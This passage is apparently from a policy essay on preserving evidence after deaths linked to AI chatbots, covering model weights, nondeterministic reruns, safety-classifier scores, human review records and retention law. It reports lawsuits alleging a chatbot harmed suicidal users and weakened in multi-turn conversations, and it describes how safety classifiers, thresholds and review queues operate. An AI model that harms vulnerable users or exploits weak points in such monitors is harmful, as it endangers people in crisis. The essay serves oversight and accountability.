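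A more serious objection is that each stored copy of the weights could be stolen, and an old model may be easier to misuse than a current one. The provider can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy, keeping it offline and requiring two people to unlock it. The provider will also object that the weights are its most valuable trade secret. Investigators need the model's replies rather than its weights, so an independent examiner could run agreed tests on the provider's own computers and take away only the results.

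The fullest option is to preserve the whole serving system, including the router, classifiers, memory, search tools and the code that assembles each prompt. Only this would show how the parts worked together. For example, Gray wants a court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm. With the full system, an examiner could test when such a rule would have ended Gordon's chat, and whether it would also have cut off people who were getting useful help. But this option is the hardest to justify as routine. A frozen system gets no security updates, so the provider has to run it isolated from the internet, and nobody can freeze the live web pages that a search tool consulted. The preserved system also contains details of the company's safeguards, which could help people evade them.

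A sensible compromise is to keep a runnable copy of every model that reached users, together with the code and configuration of the surrounding system. Software companies usually keep old code anyway. After a death, engineers could rebuild the parts that matter and take search results from the conversation log. The rule should cover versions that lasted only a few days and models that only a test group received. The April update was in general use for less than a week and had no name of its own, so a company might discard a model like it without thinking.

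### What developers have promised

In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, as well as future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls this a "small and low-cost first step", which weakens the argument that storing weights is too expensive. Anthropic's reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. An investigator could also benefit from the promise, although it does not cover system prompts, routers or classifiers.

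Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights would lapse if the company closed, and suggests that it arrange for someone else to take them over. This matters for investigations because an inquest or lawsuit can begin years after a death, when the developer may have failed or changed hands.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic makes no such promise for other models, because the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in line with their number. Outsiders can therefore test Claude Opus 3 without asking for the weights, but they still need the original system prompt. Otherwise, they may be testing the old model with new instructions.

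In another case, OpenAI told CBS News that Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student whose parents sued over his fatal overdose, had used a version of ChatGPT that it has since updated and no longer offers to the public. To test that version, his parents' experts would have to find out whether OpenAI kept a copy and, if so, persuade the company or a judge to let them use it.

### Why a rerun gives a different reply

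An investigator who has the right model and settings can resend the user's message, along with everything else the model received the first time. The reply will probably still differ from the original. Reusing the seed that controlled the model's random word choices would help, but other conditions would have to match too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a model's replies can vary even without deliberate randomness. The researchers set a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

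The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. A chatbot's servers process messages from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, though not the content of the other users' messages, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

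Number formats and hardware can also change a model's replies, so they belong in the provider's records. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 choices, 320 changed in the least precise of three number formats, 45 in the next and none in the most precise. Even one changed token makes a reply different, and in a test on school math problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results also varied with the type and number of chips.

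Engineers can remove this variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies matched, but in a separate speed test the method took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a reproducible reply could reduce the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that such slowdowns may explain why companies rarely use the technique outside debugging and verification.

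Newer methods make replies reproducible with less slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes replies independent of the batch while taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing methods. *BlockLock* (2026) makes one chosen request reproducible while the others continue to share a batch. But a provider can't recover the original reply by applying these methods after a death. The reruns would match each other but might not match the original, which came from a server whose batch sizes nobody recorded. To reproduce replies exactly, the provider would have to use such a method for every conversation from the start.

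The frozen model probably doesn't need to reproduce the reply, because the log already contains it. Reproducing it would mainly confirm that the provider had preserved the right model, and there is an easier way to check that. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect when a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise model, and itself studies the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. An examiner could use those probabilities to see how likely the frozen model was to write the logged reply. If the model assigns almost no probability to many of the reply's words, the provider may have preserved the wrong model or left out part of the input.

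### What repeated reruns can show

Reruns are more useful for measuring how often a model gives a harmful reply in the same situation. The examiner should write down what counts as harmful before starting, and the people who rate the replies should not know which version produced them.

Suppose an examiner reruns one exchange 400 times and the raters find 12 harmful replies, an estimated rate of 3%. Another 400 reruns would probably give a slightly different rate, so the examiner should also report a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson method, which works well for rare events, gives about 1.7% to 5.2%. The simpler textbook formula gives 1.3% to 4.7%, which is a little too low at both ends.

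A model that gives 300 harmless replies in a row could still give harmful ones about 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a service with 500 million weekly users, if one in 100,000 sent a similar message each week, a 1% rate would mean about 50 harmful replies a week.

Both sides could use the 3% result. The company could argue that the reply was rare and that its safeguards usually worked. The family could answer that testing the same exchange 100 times before launch would have had about a 95% chance of finding the problem, though only if someone had thought to test a conversation like it. They could add that the rate applies to a single reply. If a user sent 20 such messages and each carried an independent 3% risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 46%.

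The examiner could then change one thing, such as the system prompt, and run the exchange another 400 times. A much lower rate would be evidence that a safer design was available.

None of these figures can prove what caused a death. They measure how the model tends to respond, and the 3% would be the same if the user had closed the app without reading the reply. A user may have received a reply that appears only once in 1,000 reruns, or paid no attention to a common one. A jury or coroner still needs evidence about the person.

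Long conversations like Gordon's make reruns even harder. An examiner can't start at page 1 and let the chat run, because after the first different reply Gordon might have written something else. The examiner has to test one reply at a time, giving the model the real conversation up to that point. This is a narrower test because by page 200 the earlier replies have shaped the chat, and a model may continue in a tone that a different model would never have set. The examiner could learn more by giving GPT-5 the same pages to see whether it changes course, and by running both models on the first few exchanges, before the tone was set. The two sides should agree on which replies to test before anyone sees the results, because in 289 pages either could find a few that support its case.

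## Keeping safety-classifier outputs and human review records

The outputs of the safety classifiers and the notes of anyone who reviewed the conversation can show whether the company detected that a particular user was in danger. Rerunning the model can show how it tends to answer, but not what the company detected.

### From a message to a warning

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for and responds to signs of danger. Other providers that combine software with human review probably take similar steps.

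Software examines the message first. OpenAI (2025) states that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The provider should record which classifier version ran, its score in each category, and the exact material it received. Without a record of that material, nobody can tell whether a low score came from a poor classifier or from one that received a single message without its context. Low scores are worth keeping too, because a missing score could mean that the classifier found nothing or that it had crashed.

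The system then compares the score with a threshold. A provider may have several thresholds, such as a low one for showing a crisis notice and a higher one for human review. Staff adjust these thresholds, so a message that scores 0.82 might trigger a review one day but not the next. The provider therefore needs to keep a dated list of its thresholds.

Passing a threshold can trigger an automatic action. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI was starting to send some chats with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. The provider should log the action and whether it worked, since a reroute can fail when the other model is busy.

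Some chats also go into a queue for human review. A classifier doesn't have to flag them first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company also acts on reports from users and outsiders. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for deeper investigation or ban the user.

Contact with outsiders is rare. OpenAI notifies police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it doesn't share the conversation.

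The table follows an invented case through all these steps.

| Time | What happens | What the provider should record |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:42:07 p.m. | A 16-year-old sends a message | The message's number in the conversation log |
| 11:42:08 p.m. | Classifier version 14 gives it 0.87 for self-harm | The version, all category scores and the material scored |
| 11:42:08 p.m. | The score passes the thresholds for a crisis notice (0.60) and human review (0.85) | Both thresholds and the date each took effect |
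| 11:42:09 p.m. | The service shows a notice and switches models | Each action and whether it succeeded |
| 11:42:10 p.m. | The chat joins the review queue | Its priority and the reason for it |
| Wednesday, 4:10 p.m. | A reviewer opens it | Who opened it and which messages the reviewer saw |
| 4:22 p.m. | The reviewer decides to alert a parent | The decision, the reasons, the policy version and any disagreement |
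| 4:25 p.m. | The service texts the parent | The recipient, the wording and proof of delivery |

The alert took 16 hours and 43 minutes, but the reviewer had the case for only the last 15 minutes. An investigator who saw only the first and last times might blame a slow reviewer, when the queue caused most of the delay. If the chat had expired before anyone read it, the provider should have recorded that too.

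Reviewers need to document a decision to do nothing as fully as a decision to call someone. Busy reviewers are most likely to skip the note when they decide to do nothing, so the software could require them to pick a reason and write a sentence or two before closing a case.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A score is usually a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how strongly a message resembles the examples of a category, such as self-harm, that engineers used to train the classifier. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 messages that score 0.9 belong in the category. This doesn't mean the writer of such a message has a 90% chance of attempting suicide, since a nurse's question about a patient or a student's summary of a novel could also get a high score.

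Software assigns a classifier score in a fraction of a second, and the score may sit in a database until the provider deletes it, without anyone having read the message. If a company's systems gave a message a score of 0.9, a lawyer could more accurately argue that the company had the information and could have looked than that it "knew" about the user. Only the human review record can show that a person did look, and how much of the conversation that person saw.

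Scores also need context because danger is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI called these October 2025 figures an initial analysis that could change materially. Its February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate. If 0.15% of those users still had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

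Suppose 1,500 of one million users show signs of suicidal planning. The table compares two classifiers that check all one million. One is right for 99% of the users who show signs and 99% of those who don't, and the other is right for 99.8% of each group.

| Result among one million users | 99% classifier | 99.8% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users it flags | 1,485 | 1,497 |
| At-risk users it misses | 15 | 3 |
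| Other users it flags by mistake | 9,985 | 1,997 |
| Share of flagged users who are at risk | 13% | 43% |

Even the better classifier is wrong about most of the people it flags, because people who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by 666 to 1. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false alarms because a system that flagged fewer people would miss more of those in danger.

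Classifier scores can also be misleading because real danger is rare. If engineers calibrate a classifier on a test set in which half the messages concern self-harm, a score of 0.9 might mean nine correct flags for each mistaken one. But if only about one in 2,000 live messages concerns self-harm, the starting odds are 1 to 1,999. A score of 0.9 multiplies those odds by nine, giving 9 to 1,999, or a probability of less than half a percent. The starting odds are far higher for someone who wrote about suicide an hour earlier, so the score deserves much more weight. An investigator therefore needs the rest of the conversation and an account of how the company calibrated its classifier.

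### The scores in the Raine complaint

The most detailed public figures for one user come from the original complaint over Adam Raine's death, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). It alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored over 50% and 23 over 90%. It also alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that no safety device ended a conversation or notified his parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

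By these figures, 196 of the flagged messages, just over half, scored 50% or less. The threshold for a flag must have been fairly low, so "flagged" can't mean that the system rated self-harm as more likely than not. The weekly rates also don't account for all the flags. A steady rise from 2.5 flags a week at the start of December to 20 a week by the day he died would produce only about 210 of the 377. Some weeks must have had many more than 20, unless dozens of the flags came before December. Dated scores would show which weeks those were, and whether they coincided with his suicide attempts in March.

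The passage with the counts doesn't give the number of messages the system scored, which matters because Adam was a very heavy user. If the system had wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 messages, it would have produced 300 flags even if none of them showed a real risk. False flags are very unlikely to explain the counts in this case, since many of the messages in the complaint are explicit. But in a less clear case, a count without that total could easily mislead a jury.

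The complaint cites OpenAI documentation for the claim that its Moderation API, a tool that scores content for developers, detects self-harm "with up to 99.8% accuracy". By OpenAI's prevalence estimate, a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 99.85% of users. To judge a classifier, investigators therefore need its miss and false-alarm rates, measured on conversations like the one in question.

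One photograph, however, scored 0% for self-harm. Adam uploaded it hours before his death, and the complaint describes it as showing preparations for suicide. A person who had read the preceding weeks of chat would have understood it at once. The classifier may have received only the image, which would be a fault in how engineers connected the parts, or it may have had the context and failed anyway, which would be a fault in the classifier. After Adam's death, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

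Context also affects the chatbot's test results. *Raine v. OpenAI* cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% when testers asked one question at a time and 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

### Original scores and rescored chats

It is unclear where the Raine scores came from. The complaint presents them as what OpenAI's systems recorded "in real-time", but the lawyers wrote this first filing before OpenAI had to produce evidence. They could have run Adam's chats through the Moderation API themselves. The complaint attributes the 0% score to that tool by name, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the lawyers ran the chats themselves, the 377 flags would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what it detected while Adam was alive.

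A message's original score can differ greatly from one computed later. Suppose a classifier scored a message 0.42 on the night a user sent it, below the alert threshold of 0.50, and a newer classifier scores it 0.93 a year later. The original score supports the company's claim that it had no alert. The later score may help the family argue that a safer design was possible, but only if a classifier that good was available at the time. Someone who saw only the later score could wrongly conclude that staff had ignored an alert.

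By rescoring old chats with one current classifier, an investigator can compare several years on the same scale or look for earlier deaths that the company missed. Original scores are bad for comparing years because a rise in flags may only reflect a new classifier. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

However, rescoring messages later can't replace the original scores. Even if a company had preserved the old classifier, it would have to reconstruct exactly what material the classifier received, and it would still have no evidence that the live system was running that night. Storage isn't an obstacle, because a dozen two-byte scores take 24 bytes per message, or under two megabytes a year for someone who sends 78,000 messages in that time. The provider should keep the original scores and label any later ones with the date, the classifier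 version and the name of whoever ran them.

### The people who read flagged chats

Little is public about the size of OpenAI's review team. In August 2025, the company wrote that chats from users planning to harm others go to "a small team trained on our usage policies", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Sarah, a former worker quoted in the investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site, felt that she "read people’s diaries for a living".

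The team's backlog is hard to avoid. With 900 million weekly users, the 99% classifier above would flag about 10.3 million people a week. If reviewers spent three minutes on each person and read for 35 hours a week, the company would need nearly 15,000 reviewers. Sending them only the highest-scoring 1% of flagged users would cut that to about 150, but reviewers would never see most of the users who were really at risk.

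A provider should keep daily figures on its human review queue: how many chats joined it, how many a reviewer opened, the typical wait, and how many expired before anyone read them. These figures contain no one's messages, so the provider can keep them much longer than the chats. They would help a coroner tell whether a reviewer made a mistake or the company chose to employ too few reviewers, problems that call for different remedies.

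Reviewers will also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether chatbot replies to people in distress were desirable, they reached the same conclusion only 71% to 77% of the time. A quarter of qualified people might have made the same decision that looks wrong afterward. Reasons the reviewer wrote down that day are the best protection against hindsight for both the reviewer and the family.

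The written policy matters because reviewers apply the company's rules and not just their own judgment. According to Briefly, OpenAI's position at the time of the Raine suit was not to refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. A reviewer who read a suicidal user's chat and didn't call the police would therefore have been following the rules. Policies also change. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, the Raines' amended complaint draws on OpenAI's policy documents to allege that the company twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam died.

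### The Tumbler Ridge account

The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge shows how much can depend on one review decision. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

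OpenAI flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and banned it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) both cite OpenAI for the month. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity did not meet its referral threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Republic adds that OpenAI saw no credible or imminent planning, and that employees contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting.

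The families give a different account. Seven sued in April, and on September 2 people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. These complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that leaders vetoed the recommendation, according to a summary of the suits in Claims Journal (2026). The plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, who heads global affairs, or someone under him, and allege that Sam Altman ratified the decision. They make that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

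Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part, and said the investigators report to him. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether those investigators recommended a referral. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

A good human review record would settle much of this. It would name everyone who took part, preserve a recommendation even after someone overruled it, and show which test the reviewers applied. It could also clear up a smaller discrepancy about how the account was labelled. OpenAI says it identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", whereas the lawsuits give the label as "gun violence activity" with "planning" or "attack planning". Reviewers would have had much less warning from a broad category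 that catches thousands of accounts than from a specific label about planning an attack.

In late February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, it would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. Investigators would want to know whether anyone went back to recently banned accounts, but only if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting. A dated policy history would show when the criteria changed.

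Van Rootselaar also opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI says it learned of this only after the shooting, although its current policy is to look for banned users who return. The ban record should list the identifiers the company kept, such as an email address or device number, and the checks the company ran on new accounts. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the second account was hard to detect or the company didn't look for it. Keeping identifiers only for people banned over serious threats would limit the effect on everyone else's privacy.

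British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced in September that the province was suing OpenAI in California. She said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

### Whether keeping scores punishes companies that look

The case against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge now centers on the fact that the company ran a detection system, had people read the results and banned the user. A company without a classifier would have flagged nothing and had no recommendation to veto. If the law treats each saved score as proof of what a company knew, providers could conclude that the easiest defense is to stop monitoring, which would leave users in danger worse off.

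I would not dismiss this, but it proves less than it seems to.

Ignorance is a weak defense. The Raine complaint argues that under California law a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable", so a company that avoided looking for a danger could still lose if the danger was knowable. A jury may also be harsher on a company that had no safeguards than on one whose safeguards failed.

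Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. California's law on companion chatbots also requires a protocol, and from July 2027 operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It is less clear how far these laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Where such a duty applies to every competitor, a company gains no competitive advantage by switching its classifier off, and it can use saved scores to prove compliance.

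Scores can also show that a safeguard worked. Suppose a service moves a chat to a more careful model when a message scores 0.85 or more. Messages that score 0.84 and 0.86 are probably much alike, so the company can compare the replies just below and just above the threshold. If 3% of replies are harmful just below it and 1% just above, the switch probably caused the difference. The company could use that result in court or to justify lowering the threshold. It can't make the comparison if it keeps only the scores that triggered an alert.

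The objection is stronger against pressure to report more users to the police. OpenAI has argued that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). The false-alarm figures support this concern, because a company that feared a lawsuit over every unreported flag might send police to thousands of homes where nobody was in danger. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Geist (2026) takes the other side in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. Under either policy, outsiders would need review records to check whether a company was reporting too few users or too many.

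Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk companies take on by looking for safety problems, without letting them destroy evidence. US law already shields certain internal hospital safety analyses from malpractice suits but leaves the patient's medical record open to the court. A similar rule for chatbot providers would protect candid reviews, written after a death, in which staff discuss what they should have done. The original classifier scores, thresholds and reviewers' notes would stay available because they are the closest equivalent to a medical record.

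## Setting retention periods under privacy law

Providers delete many of their records after a set time, called the retention period. Investigators would like long periods, so that evidence still exists when someone asks for it. Privacy law mostly favors shorter ones, to protect users whose chats no investigator will ever need.

### What companies keep now

ChatGPT's saved chats stay on the account until the user deletes them. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same limit for its chatbot, Claude. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Character.AI's July 2026 privacy policy sets no fixed retention periods, according to an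 automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026).

| Company | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Safety-flagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No separate period; longer if security or the law requires it |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | No separate period | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the scores |
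| Google | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit by choice | No fixed period; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | 72 hours | No separate period; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
| Character.AI | As long as necessary | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |

Of the four developers, only Anthropic publishes a retention period specifically for flagged chats, and it covers chats flagged for violating its usage policy. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts may not be breaking any rule, so the chats a coroner most needs could disappear within 30 days of deletion. Anthropic can also keep the scores from its flagging systems for five years longer than the chats. By the third year, it might hold a score indicating danger but no messages to check it against, which would help an investigator very little and could be unfair to the user.

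Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, but it disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so it may be unable to find them under a dead person's name. OpenAI's 30-day limit doesn't cover chats it has already de-identified, and Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Both companies' de-identified chats may be just as hard to match to a death.

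Character.AI seems to keep a great deal of chat data in practice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in January that the company was archiving chats after six months without activity, starting with those from 2022, and deleting none. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Character.AI keep some information despite a deletion request, "for legal compliance and to secure our Services". An investigator might find years of conversation there, but the company has not committed to keeping it. Vague terms like these are common. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six AI developers, found that their privacy policies often leave out essential information.

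### How long a deleted chat has to last

Suppose a user deletes a chat *d* days before dying, and someone asks the provider to preserve it *L* days after the death. The chat survives only if:

**deletion period > d + L**

If a user deletes a chat 10 days before dying and the request arrives 45 days after the death, the provider needs to keep deleted chats for more than 55 days. A 30-day period is 25 days too short, and with a 45-day delay the provider would lose every chat the user deleted before dying, even those deleted minutes before.

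For a temporary chat, *d* runs from the end of the chat. Google's 72 hours would be enough only if *d* and *L* added up to less than three days. For example, the chat could take place the day before the death and someone could contact the company the day after it. If a relative closes the account after the death, *d* is negative. If they close it 20 days after the death and ask for the records on day 45, the chats have to be kept for more than 25 days after the closure, so a 30-day period might just be enough.

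The published retention periods are maximums, so a chat that a company promises to delete "within 30 days" could be gone on the second day. To make retention reliable, a provider also has to set a minimum period.

Real delays can be much longer than 45 days. Mathias Habib's relatives say police left them without information for three months, and police found Charlotte Leader about a year after her last messages to ChatGPT. No reasonable retention period for deleted chats would cover a case like hers.

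A provider can either lengthen the deletion period for every user or shorten *L*, which affects only the person who died. If the provider let police and families report a death and froze the account within seven days, a 30-day deletion period would save chats deleted up to 22 days before the death, provided they were kept for the full 30 days.

California generally gives a family two years to sue for wrongful death. If a provider kept flagged chats for exactly two years, a chat written 10 days before a death would be deleted 10 days before the family's deadline.

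### What European law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose (storage limitation). The data must also be relevant and necessary for that purpose (data minimization). Neither law sets a fixed retention period, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it to a regulator.

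Chats might help to investigate a death, which is a real purpose for keeping them but a weak justification for keeping everyone's. Based on World Health Organization figures, about nine in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 users of a service with 900 million users would die by suicide each year, and most of their deaths would probably be unrelated to a chatbot. The provider would be keeping the chats of about 11,000 people for each user who died by suicide.

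A company also needs a lawful basis, one of six permitted grounds for using personal data. Google relies on several for Gemini, including its contract with the user and "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its reasons against the user's rights. Google lists protecting the public, updating safety classifiers and enforcing legal claims among those interests. Legitimate interests could probably also cover retention for death investigations if the period were short. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a lawful basis for its processing.

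Chats about suicide will usually count as health data, which needs a further justification. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so they probably cover a self-harm score, even a mistaken one. Explicit consent is one possible justification, but users can withdraw it. UK law has a separate condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk, but it suits a system that looks for danger while someone is alive better than an archive for use after a death.

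A company can also justify keeping data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It must normally respond to an erasure request within a month, but it may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for a legal claim or to comply with a legal obligation. This justification is strong for one person's chats after a death, when a claim is a real prospect, but weak for keeping hundreds of millions of people's deleted chats in case a family sues. European law therefore supports freezing a dead person's account much more firmly than it supports a longer retention period for everyone.

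The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data. EU countries can add their own rules, and Denmark's law protects people's data for ten years after death. UK data protection law covers only living people, so a dead user's privacy there depends mainly on other rules, such as confidentiality.

Data protection law can still apply to a conversation log after the account holder dies, because chats are rarely about one person. Someone in distress may write about a sister's eating disorder, a partner's drinking or a friend who also talked about suicide. Those people keep their rights after the user dies. The sister could ask the provider to erase what the chats reveal about her, and the provider would have to decide whether an inquest or lawsuit needed that passage.

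### US state law and the EU AI Act

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's law forbids companies from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Companies must also publish how long they keep each category, or the criteria they use to decide. Consumers can ask for deletion, and a company normally has 45 days to respond, which it can extend once by another 45 days. The law makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and it doesn't prevent a company from defending itself in court.

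Maryland is stricter. A company there may collect or use sensitive data, including health data, only if that is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. Keeping records for a possible inquest isn't necessary to provide the conversation a chatbot user requests, so the provider would have to rely on one of the law's exemptions. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and most are closer to California's than to Maryland's on this point. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information about mental health, including inferences. Its deletion right extends to archives and backups, and consumers can sue companies that violate the act. A federal rule forbids online services from keeping personal information about children under 13 indefinitely.

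A single retention schedule that satisfies the strictest states is easier to operate and to explain to users than separate schedules for different states. With separate schedules, a provider may not know which one applies, because it may not know where a user lives, and people move.

The EU AI Act's rule on keeping logs applies to high-risk AI systems, which don't include general chatbots. Providers of high-risk systems and organizations that use them must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The high-risk category covers a list of uses, such as screening job applicants or grading exams, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because a user mentions suicide. The rule could apply to a mental health app that counts as a medical device, or to a chatbot that a company adapts for one of the listed uses. Even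 then, the logs have to record events that help trace how the system worked, which need not include the full conversation.

The EU's 2026 amendments also delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to document serious incidents, but those don't set a retention period for ordinary users' chats.

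### The costs of keeping more

The first privacy argument against long retention is that people would stop writing about some subjects. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance. Similarly, a teenager who expects a permanent record may not mention suicide to a chatbot, and would then never see the crisis line it might have offered. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because many people never read privacy policies, and Character.AI attracted millions of users without promising to delete anything by a fixed date.

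In 2020, a criminal who had stolen therapy records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, sent ransom demands to individual patients. The breach affected about 33,000 people. A breach of a chatbot archive could expose far more people, but deleting chats sooner would limit what attackers could steal.

Police can also use retained chats for purposes most users never considered. In 2022, Nebraska police obtained Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter in an abortion investigation. Chats kept to help coroners could likewise become evidence in a prosecution for illegal abortion or reveal a user's immigration status.

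Another risk is that a different company may end up with the chats, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The package included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given flagged users. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

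Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that chats will move with the platform so users can continue their conversations, that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, and that no data from under-18 accounts will transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examined an earlier contract with the same buyer, before the price rose to over $32 million. Under that contract, Character.AI's assurances about users' consent would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer required a court finding that it was not liable for past chats.

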